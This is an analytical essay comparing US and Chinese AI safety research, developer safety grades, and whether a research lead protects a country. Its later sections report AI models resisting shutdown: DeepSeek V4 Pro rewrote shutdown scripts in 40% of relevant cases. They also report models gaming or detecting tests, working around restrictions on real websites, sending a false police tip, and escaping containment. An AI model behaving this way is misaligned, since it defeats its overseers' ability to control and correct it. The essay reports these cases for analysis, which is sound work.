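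The number of dedicated staff at developers is probably the best measure of who works on the most advanced models, and the American lead appears much larger in staff than in papers. Even 150 American alignment staff would be twice the estimate for China, whereas the American lead in papers had probably shrunk to about 1.2 to 1 by 2024. The larger gap in staff fits the evidence that American organisations do much of their most relevant work outside journals. However, the staff ratio rests on one estimate for China and an educated guess for the United States, so it is too uncertain to quote as fact.

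Developers could settle this question with little effort by each publishing how many people work mainly on alignment and control, which jobs that count includes, and what share of the company's computing power those people use. These figures would be better evidence of a country's ability to handle a misbehaving model than another thousand papers, and the companies must already have most of them.

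## Can other countries use the leader's safety research?

Other countries can mostly use the leader's safety research. Once researchers publish a safety method, developers anywhere can try it, and several methods have already spread between the United States, Britain and China. But using a method well takes skilled people and computing power, and the paper rarely contains everything they need to know.

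A national share shows who wrote the papers, which is different from who has the knowledge in them. Chinese institutions had authors on 12% of the AI safety articles in ETO's count, but an engineer in Hangzhou can read the other 88% too. In principle, a country that had published nothing could know as much about AI safety as the United States.

### Methods that have crossed borders

In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles and the model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them. A model, rather than a person, then judges which of two answers fits better, and the developers train on those judgements. Two years later DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on the V3 model that it had used this approach, with V3's own votes as feedback. DeepSeek reported better scores in subjective evaluations, which isn't evidence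 that people could control the model better. Still, it evidently had little trouble getting an American alignment method to work on a very large model.

American researchers also use safety research from China. In 2023 a team at Peking University released BeaverTails, a collection of more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs labeled for harmfulness. The following year the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used it to help test WildGuard, a filter that detects harmful requests and answers.

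Both examples are mainly about what chatbots say to their users. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) deals more directly with loss of control. The lab tested 18 models (eight Chinese, nine American and one French) for seven kinds of risk, including deceiving people, hiding their abilities during a test and copying themselves to other computers. For each risk it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should stop.

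No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. A few models that reason before answering crossed the yellow line for deception or self-copying, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The lab couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the findings "rhyme with" those of Western laboratories.

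Some of Shanghai AI Lab's tools and ideas came from abroad. It used Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, alongside a Chinese platform called OpenCompass. It also looked for models that appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing a hidden "mesa-objective", a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 in work connected with MIRI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the lab's February update, examined five risks in more detail and tested ways to reduce them. All the models in the 2025 assessment are now old, so we can learn little about current ones from its results. But the lab's ability to run these tests on its rivals' models shows that it isn't cut off from Western safety research.

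Countries also use each other's models. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* (2026) examined the 5,290 papers from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference. Meta's Llama models were a key part of 106 papers with authors in China, and Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 with authors in the United States. These papers cover all of AI, but open-weight models are especially useful for safety research. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that some alignment and interpretability research needs direct access to a model's internal numbers. An American student who needs a capable model for this kind of research may well choose a Chinese one.

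### What a paper leaves out

Around 1970, Canadian defence scientists announced a new kind of gas laser, and several British laboratories tried to build one. The sociologist Harry Collins found in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody had succeeded from written sources alone. Every laboratory that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one.

Economists call the missing part tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that no set of instructions can be complete, and that people learn the rest by working alongside someone more experienced. In AI safety, tacit knowledge might be a sense of when a monitor scores very well because the test is flawed, or of how much safety training a model can take before it starts refusing harmless requests.

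Someone also has to test the methods. ICLR and ICML, two of the three conferences in the AI Safety Research Tracker, accepted about 1,000 safety papers in 2026. A Chinese company with ten alignment staff, the high end of CMLKevin and Sun's estimate, could read them all in about a year if each person read two a week. It could test only a handful, because trying a method on a large model can take weeks and a lot of computing power.

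Access to models is less of a problem for China than for some American allies. A Chinese developer can apply a new interpretability method to its own best model as soon as it reads the paper. Researchers in Canada or Australia may understand the method just as well, but they have to use open-weight models or whatever access a foreign company gives them. Even with open weights, Tse and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can fully reproduce a model's training without the data and code.

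These obstacles didn't keep China well behind in AI research generally. In *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared the topics of Chinese and American papers over time and found that the lag between them had disappeared by 2018. They credit open access to papers and algorithms, and Chinese researchers who worked abroad or came home. Chinese papers still lagged on measures of quality, but a country that can catch up in its choice of topics can probably close much of the remaining gap.

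AI agents should make it easier for other countries to use the leader's safety research. An agent can now read a paper, write the code and try dozens of variations, which replaces some of the know-how that people used to pick up in person. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so almost any country with enough computers can get this help.

Leading countries are sometimes willing to share safety methods. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both sides wanted to avoid an accident, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

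Many AI safety methods are hard to separate from the technology they protect. Training a model on human feedback can make it more useful as well as better behaved, so a government might hesitate to help a rival do it. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon can involve sensitive information about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could more safely cooperate on shared protocols and on ways to verify what each side is doing with AI.

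### Are American and Chinese researchers moving apart?

People pass on know-how most easily by working together, so joint papers are a rough guide to where it goes. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. They wanted to know which pairs of countries work together more than their size would predict. For each year they generated 500 random networks that kept, on average, each country's number of partners and joint papers, but otherwise left it to chance who worked with whom. They then scored each real link:

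*z* = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation across the random networks

Raw counts of joint papers favour big countries. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 joint papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians. But those 52 were 15% of Tunisia's joint papers, while the 198 were 5% of Italy's.

Gallo and colleagues treated a tie between two countries as significant if its average *z* for 2017 to 2021 was above 2. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with strong historical connections. The United States and China had no significant tie with each other. Their researchers had written more joint papers than those of any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number kept rising, but more slowly than expected from the random networks. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern.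 Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, Canada and Japan moved closer to both.

Politics may explain only part of this. Most of the largest AI producers drifted apart by the same statistical measure, including the most productive countries within Europe, even though France and Germany are not in a technology war. Big research communities seem to attract smaller partners more than they attract each other.

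Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a more recent period, using 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science database. They describe a Western-led network until 2009, China's rise until 2016, a peak of collaboration from 2017 to 2021, and "strategic bifurcation" since then. China publishes the most, but the United States still has more influence over the network's structure. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Zhang found that American-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019.

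Other counts suggest that the United States and China still work together a good deal. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) describes data up to 2024 in which China is the strongest AI research collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union. At NeurIPS, WIRED found that American and Chinese institutions collaborated on 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) in 2025. Two years at one conference can't settle how collaboration is changing, but the drop doesn't look like a collapse.

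All these figures are for AI research in general. For safety research, Bucknall and colleagues found that a large majority of American work had no foreign co-author. Where there was one, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. So China seems to be America's biggest partner by count in safety, as it is in AI as a whole, but nobody seems to have checked whether the two countries write fewer joint safety papers than their size would predict.

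The pattern is slightly different in research on bias, one part of the broad field, where *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 29 joint American-British papers and 13 joint American-Chinese ones. Those 13 were 22% of China's 60 papers but only 3% of America's 389. If the two countries stopped working together on bias, Chinese researchers would be affected far more than Americans.

Relations got worse in March 2026, when NeurIPS published rules that appeared to ban institutions under American sanctions, including the Chinese companies Huawei and SenseTime. The organisers withdrew the rules four days later, apologised, and said they had meant a much narrower list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups. But in its *Statement* (2026) of 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and refused to recognise papers accepted there as academic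 achievements. It kept to that position after the apology.

Chinese scientists can still read every NeurIPS paper, but they will miss the conversations at the conference, where a researcher can ask why a method failed on her own model. The dispute may also distort future counts. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit papers, so China's share of safety papers at NeurIPS could fall in 2026 even if its researchers did as much work as before.

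Some contact continues in person. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia AI delegation went to OpenAI's headquarters in October to brief technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. The Americans particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, which is hard to learn from a paper.

### Laboratories and people with two countries

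ETO's rankings list each organisation under a single country, but Google DeepMind is a London laboratory with an American owner. DeepMind is not among ETO's top ten companies, so either it had fewer than 76 articles or ETO counts its work in Google's 363. If ETO does count it there, and researchers in London wrote a third of the 363 articles, moving that third to Britain would raise the British total by 5% and lower the American total by 1%.

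The problem is much bigger in research more closely related to loss of control, where DeepMind had authors on more of the tracker's safety papers than OpenAI or Anthropic did. No method of dividing credit for papers can show both Britain's access to DeepMind's experts and Google's control over its models and computers. In an emergency, British officials could meet with those experts within an hour. But Google owns the models and computers, so the British government would need Google's agreement, or a law compelling it, to use them.

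Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing is a similar case. Bucknall and colleagues write that Bill Gates set it up in 1998, and that a team there under Kaiming He introduced "deep residual nets" in 2015, which made it practical to train much deeper networks. Developers everywhere adopted the design, which was developed in China at an American-owned laboratory. Kaiming He has since moved to the United States.

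MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. These figures cover all of AI, and the Chinese-educated share may be lower in safety research. Counting researchers who studied in China as American makes sense for measuring who could help an American developer today, but they would take their know-how with them if they went home.

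The supply of new researchers from China may already be shrinking. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. A count of papers from 2019 to 2024 doesn't reflect that loss, which will affect American research later.

Jointly written reports are difficult in another way. However we split the credit for the *International AI Safety Report*, every country can use the whole report. Tse and colleagues do exactly that in their framework. They draw on the report, on a preliminary report by a United Nations scientific panel and on the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities. Their framework would itself count as purely Chinese, since all eight contributors work for Concordia AI or Z.AI, even though they discussed it at workshops in Paris and Shanghai and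 thank foreign researchers for suggestions. (They left loss of control out of the list of risks it covers, because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make that risk worse.)

### What is left of the lead

Suppose we could measure everything useful that people know about keeping AI under control, and that published research came to 100 units. Say American developers have another 20 units that they have never published, and Chinese developers have 5. If the Americans can use all the published research, their lead depends on how much of it the Chinese can use:

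| Published research that Chinese developers can use | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 120 | 105 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Three-quarters | 120 | 80 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Half | 120 | 55 | 2.2 to 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the published research. If Chinese researchers had written twice as many of the papers, the table would change only by as much as the experience made Chinese developers better at using everyone's work. It probably would have helped to some extent, because people who do research learn to recognise which results they can trust, which is another reason to count the skilled people at developers rather than the papers.

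The other 20 units are unpublished, but American companies are unlikely to keep them to themselves forever, because staff change jobs and rivals often work out how to do something once they know it's possible. Most of this advantage is therefore temporary. If an American company found a reliable way to catch models hiding their abilities, it might have the method to itself for a year. That head start would be extremely valuable if the first model that required the method was American and arrived during that year.

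## Do countries that publish more safety research build safer AI systems?

They may, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American-owned, have the best safety grades, as we would expect if a lead in research produced safer models. But some other American developers get worse grades than Chinese ones, and the American advantage is much clearer in what companies publish about safety than in how their models behave.

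A fair comparison has to separate results on misuse from results on loss of control. A model resists misuse when it refuses to help people do harm. Behaviour that bears on loss of control includes avoiding shutdown, deceiving developers and copying itself to other computers.

### Grades for nine developers

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index. Its reviewers had evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Overall, the five American developers average 1.78 points, about a C-, and the three Chinese ones average 0.74, about a D-. The gap varies a great deal by area:

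| Area | American average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |

(These averages convert the published letter grades into the institute's points, where a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. They count Google DeepMind as American.)

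American companies are far ahead in the areas where reviewers mostly read companies' own accounts of their tests, plans and rules. They are barely ahead in current harms, the one area the institute describes as covering demonstrated results. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- in that area, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI (F).

The near-tie is a little unfair to the American companies, because the area includes real-world incidents and military work as well as test scores, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will face more lawsuits. Reviewers cited alleged wrongful deaths connected with OpenAI's and Google's products. On the standard safety tests, Anthropic and OpenAI did best, Alibaba did better than a reviewer expected, and DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the others.

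The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and its choice of indicators reflects that. Companies get credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and for answering the institute's survey. Neither indicator is aimed at China, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. The institute tried to be fair by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. It also admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. So the Chinese developers' zero for risk assessment could mean that they don't test their models for severe risks, or that they do but don't publish the results.

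### Resistance to misuse

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes results from HELM Safety, a Stanford project that runs the same five sets of tests on many models. The tests cover social bias, dangerous requests, hostile conversations and whether a model refuses too often. Most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1.

A model's country of origin was a poor guide to its rank. Of the 21 models from 2025, Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, ranked third, behind two OpenAI models. Alibaba's Qwen 3 ranked above Google's Gemini 3 Pro and one of Anthropic's Claude models. DeepSeek's two models were near the bottom, but xAI's Grok 4 was last. One of the five test sets comes from Anthropic, which might have given Claude models an advantage, though none ranked in the top three.

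All these models are now old, and Stanford HAI warns that the tests may be too coarse to separate the leading ones. Ren and colleagues also found that tests of this kind can reward general capability. The HELM Safety results are good evidence that developers in both countries can train a chatbot to refuse ordinary harmful requests, but weak evidence about which country's models best resist a determined attacker.

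Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Stanford HAI reports that every model became less safe when testers used them in AILuminate, another set of safety tests. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured the effect on a recent Chinese model. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails, which are extra protections around a model, improved its resistance to these attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the biggest gain in biology.

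DeepSeek commissioned and paid for this assessment, which may have biased it. Concordia AI says it agreed the fee in advance, designed and ran the tests itself, and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with DeepSeek's previous version, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. With guardrails, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. It was also much more reluctant than the previous version to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less reluctant than the other companies' models.

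Government tests add little evidence on this question. The American centre, then called CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. Like the British comparison of hacking skills, this evaluation measured what the model can do, and a model that is eight months behind could behave better or worse than its rivals. CAISI also belongs to a department whose job is to promote American industry, so its results on Chinese models would be more convincing if another country's institute reproduced them.

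*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a round of official tests by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Chinese companies register to have their models tested, and CAICT then issues certificates and publishes results. This is a reasonable way to raise standards, but a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register. The tests also don't include American models, so the results can't show which country does better.

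Moonshot tried a different way to prevent misuse with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking. Moonshot gave up some capability for safety, which is more than many companies do, but the weights are public, so anyone with enough skill and data can try to restore the missing knowledge.

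### Behaviour that bears on loss of control

There is much less evidence on loss of control, and the most regular source is the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, run by the Chinese organization Concordia AI. It tests models from leading developers worldwide for risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its first report covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the risk from OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low and stable, while the loss-of-control risk from xAI's Grok models rose sharply. All three companies are American and could draw on the same national research.

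In May 2026 Concordia AI announced that protection against misuse was improving while safety from loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise could come from changes to the tests, since Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July, and some probably comes from more capable models.

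The stagnation is the more interesting result because it came during the boom in safety papers that the AI Safety Research Tracker recorded. If more papers quickly made models easier to control, the effect should have started to show. Perhaps developers need longer to adopt the methods, or too few of the papers were about control. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute offered another explanation: interpretability, the tracker's largest subject, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention".

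In Concordia AI's assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods, which limited its ability to resist shutdown successfully.

Even the 40% is uncertain, because the model often detected that it was being tested. It might then behave better than usual because someone may check its behaviour, or worse because the test has no real consequences. Concordia AI therefore advises caution with the shutdown results. It also noticed that the model sometimes looked up answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem.

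Concordia AI has some reasons to be lenient with Chinese developers, since it does consulting work and DeepSeek paid it for this assessment. Its decision to publish the 40% figure suggests that it isn't trying very hard to protect its client. A tester with no commercial ties would still be better, but such testers are rare in the United States as well. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that Google DeepMind and OpenAI also pay some of their outside testers.

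Model rankings can also change with the test. *DeepSight* (February 2026), a set of tools for testing language models, reported results for 14 models on nine severe risks. The best and worst overall scores were about 13 percentage points apart. No model came first on more than two risks, and eight models came first on at least one. Someone could therefore probably make their own country's models look safest by choosing which risk to report.

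### What developers disclose

The clearest difference between countries is whether their developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. All five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index have published one, but the three Chinese developers and Mistral, the French company that ranked last, have not.

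Research is probably not the main reason for this difference. California and the European Union now expect large developers to publish such documents, and the institute notes that American companies updated theirs as legal deadlines approached. Chinese companies tend to leave safety standards to the government. xAI also has a framework, but reviewers found that it names nobody with decision-making authority and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

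SemiAnalysis' estimate that 3.6% of models have published safety results covers only Chinese developers, so it can't show that American companies disclose more, although they very likely do. The percentage also depends on what counts as a model. If a company publishes safety results only for its main model, its disclosure rate is 100% when that is its only release, but 2% when it also releases 49 small variants.

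Stanford HAI checked which of nine well-known safety and responsibility tests developers had reported results for, across seven leading models from the United States, China and France. Out of 63 possible results, developers had reported five: three for Claude Opus 4.5, one for GPT-5.2 and one for Mistral 3 Large. DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI had reported none. Developers also run their own tests, but outsiders can't compare the results if each company chooses different ones.

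The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the same chapter reproduces, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about building and releasing their models. In 2025 Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. The five American companies average 33 and the two Chinese ones 29. The index covers training data, labour and computing power as well as risks, so it measures general openness more than safety disclosure. IBM scored highest, at 95, but few people would consider it a frontier developer.

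Chinese disclosure seems to be improving. Tencent has published an 81-page system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) for its model Hy4. DeepSeek, which got an F overall from the Future of Life Institute, commissioned Concordia AI's assessment and accepted having no veto over the findings. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in the autumn of 2026 that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages and that ByteDance had a new safety department.

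A long system card can still leave out what matters, which is how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave, what they found and what would have stopped the release. Anthropic publishes more of this information than most companies, but METR, which had access to non-public material, judged one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate for ruling out misalignment.

### Failures at the companies that publish most

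Several of 2026's best-known failures happened at leading American developers. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the harm minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

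OpenAI had a containment failure in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and staff can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These companies employ some of the world's best safety researchers, so a lead in research evidently doesn't prevent basic failures of containment. One reason may be that the failures happened during testing and internal work, which outsiders rarely examine. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had pointed out this lack of outside scrutiny before the autumn's disclosures. Only OpenAI said how its outside testing related to internal use, and that testing finished after staff had been using the model widely for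 some time.

It would be wrong to conclude that American models are harder to control than Chinese ones because we know of more American failures. The number of incidents on the public record depends on three things:

*public incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share of those published*

With invented numbers, a careful developer can easily look worse than a careless one:

| | Actual incidents | Noticed | Published | On the public record |
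|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 20 | 80% | 75% of those noticed | 12 |
| Careless developer | 100 | 20% | 10% of those noticed | 2 |

The careless developer has five times as many incidents as the other developer, but only a sixth as many on record. If it hired better staff and began publishing what they found, it would have more recorded incidents even as its models became safer.

Even a company that is looking for incidents can have difficulty noticing them. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a police website, and the company took two months to detect and report it. Philadelphia's police called the delay unacceptable, with some justification.

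Public databases add another bias. The AI Incident Database listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Its editors rely on submitted reports, and Stanford HAI notes that its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. A chatbot failure in the United States is therefore more likely to be listed than one in China.

Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. Outsiders have tested very few of them for loss of control. The known report of Kimi K3's escape from a restricted test environment came from Britain's AI Security Institute, not from Moonshot, the model's developer. Thorbecke wants American and Chinese companies and researchers to have direct channels for sharing safety information. These channels would help if companies used them to report failures privately, since a developer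 has good reason to keep quiet when it expects a rival to exploit its honesty.

### Why the comparison says little about cause

If we accept the Future of Life Institute's overall scores, the American developer outscores the Chinese one in 13 of the 15 possible pairings. If we shuffled the nationalities at random among the eight companies, the Americans would do at least this well in four of the 56 possible arrangements, or 7%. Most scientists would call that suggestive and ask for more data, but there are hardly any more frontier developers to add.

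Europe supports the theory only if we count Google DeepMind as European. The European Union leads in regulation, and European institutions had 18% of the world's safety articles in ETO's 2025 release, compared with China's 12%. Yet Mistral scored 0.33, below every Chinese developer in the index. Including Google DeepMind, which is based in London, raises the European average to 1.17, above China's.

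The developers' models also differ in capability, and a more capable model can do more damage with the same bad tendencies. If one model tries to escape in 1% of tests and succeeds in half of its attempts, it escapes in 0.5% of tests. If another tries in 10% of tests but succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, it escapes in 0.1%. The first model is five times as likely to escape, even though it is better aligned. DeepSeek's model could be safer than an American one today because it is worse at escaping, and then become more dangerous as it improves.

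A better test would compare models of equal ability, such as a new DeepSeek model and an American one released eight months earlier. But testers usually compare the newest models, and the American developer may have used older safety methods for the earlier model.

Open-weight release also complicates the comparison. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can add guardrails, monitor use and withdraw the model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these controls. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 12% figure for rewriting shutdown scripts better reflects the guarded service, and the 40% figure better reflects a downloaded copy without guardrails. Comparing a Chinese model without guardrails to an American one with them would mostly measure the effect of the guardrails. American companies release some open-weight models too, so the best test would compare open-weight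 models from both countries without guardrails.

Money is another possible explanation for the American advantage. A rich company can hire researchers who publish, pay for thorough tests and build good guardrails. Its country would then have many papers and safer models even if nobody used the papers. Safety problems could also lead to more research, because a developer whose models do alarming things has more reason to study safety and more to write about.

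Changes over time are a slightly better test than a single ranking. In Stanford HAI's count of responsible-AI papers, China overtook the United States in 2025, after producing less than half as many the year before. If national output quickly made models safer, Chinese developers should have gained on American ones in 2026. But between the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 safety indices, Z.ai fell from a D to a D- and DeepSeek from a D to an F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. This evidence is also weak, partly because the American total fell by exactly half in a year when the conferences accepted 19% more of these papers overall, so the counting method may have changed.

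Safety research may still be useful. Developers everywhere can read published papers, so good research could make every country's models safer without creating any difference between them. Comparing countries would then show no benefit.

### Differences between companies

The best-supported pattern is that safety varies more between companies than between countries. In the institute's index, the best and worst American developers are 2.01 points apart, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Between the last two editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, although both worked in the same country and had access to the same published research.

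Nathan Labenz's claim that most of the gap would vanish without OpenAI and Anthropic is nearly right by this measure. Excluding those two reduces the American lead from 1.04 points to 0.59. Excluding Google DeepMind as well reduces it to 0.25, leaving Meta and xAI together only slightly ahead of the Chinese companies. The three excluded companies also do a lot of the research on loss of control, so the link between research and safety may be real for companies that apply their own research to their models, but it would be a mistake to extend it to the whole country.

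A company can also make its models safer quickly without a change in its country's share of safety research. Concordia AI found that the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version. China's share of the world's safety papers can't have changed much in four months, so DeepSeek most likely put more effort into safety or used methods that were already available.

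## Would a research lead be enough for one country to control advanced AI alone?

A research lead would almost certainly not be enough for one country to control advanced AI alone. Anthropic, the American developer with the best safety grades, can't yet show that safety research is what keeps its models under control, and nobody knows how much more research the problem needs. Even if one country solved it, a rival's failure could still do that country enormous harm.

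### Why the risk from recent models is low

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* made eight claims to argue that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that a severe and pervasive fault unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely.

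Anthropic gives four reasons for ruling out such a fault: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. It rates two of them as showing only that a fault is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can make a strong case together, but only if they don't share a weakness, and these may. Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which would cast doubt on both the latest test results and the good record of earlier models. If a pervasive fault did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only somewhat likely to limit the harm.

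Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, the American non-profit that tests frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

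An AI system can be safe to use because it isn't capable enough to escape human control. That is a good reason not to worry about it, but it doesn't show how well the system has been trained to accept control, and it will no longer apply once the system becomes capable enough to escape.

The review gives Anthropic's critics only limited support. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as fairly lightweight, since they worked only from the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't remove anything. A longer investigation might have found better evidence of safety. But the examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

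In 2025 Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found it unlikely that Opus 4 was hiding misaligned reasoning, partly because of the same argument, that the model wasn't capable enough to do so. Models have improved a great deal since then, so each new assessment can rely less on what they can't do.

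That room may now be shrinking faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated research, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a leading developer and its outside reviewers can't agree on whether a model has reached a warning threshold, a government would be unwise to assume it will know when the risk stops being low.

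Better testing would help, but testing is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could release a model without discovering its dangerous capabilities. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act early may adopt useless rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. A country that relies on its research lead is in effect waiting, unless it can tell when the lead is no longer enough.

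### How much is a lead worth?

We can estimate the value of a lead without knowing how much research control requires, as long as the estimate reflects how little we know. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that keeping the most advanced AI under control takes between 1 and 10,000 units of research, and that the amount is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. This spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. If we spread it evenly on an ordinary scale, there would be a 90% chance that control takes more than 1,000 units, so we would be assuming from the start that control is very hard.

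A country that has done *R* units of research has then done enough with probability

log₁₀(*R*) ÷ 4.

If a rival has done 100 units of research, it has a 50% chance of having done enough. A leader with 1.75 times as much, the American advantage in ETO's six-year count, has done 175 units and has a 56% chance. The lead adds 6 percentage points (log₁₀ 1.75 is 0.243, and a quarter of that is 0.061), and it would add the same amount if the rival had done 10 units or 1,000.

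We can also look at how often the lead would matter:

| Research needed | Who has done enough | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 units | Both countries | 50% |
| 100 to 175 units | Only the leader | 6% |
| More than 175 units | Neither country | 44% |

The leader does better than its rival only in the middle row. In the other 94% of cases, the two countries succeed or fail together. The leader is much more likely to fail along with its rival than to benefit from being ahead.

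The lead is worth more if we know more precisely how much research is needed:

| Range of possible requirements | Gain from a lead of 1.2 to 1 | Gain from a lead of 1.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-thousand-fold | 2 points | 6 points |
| Hundredfold | 4 points | 12 points |
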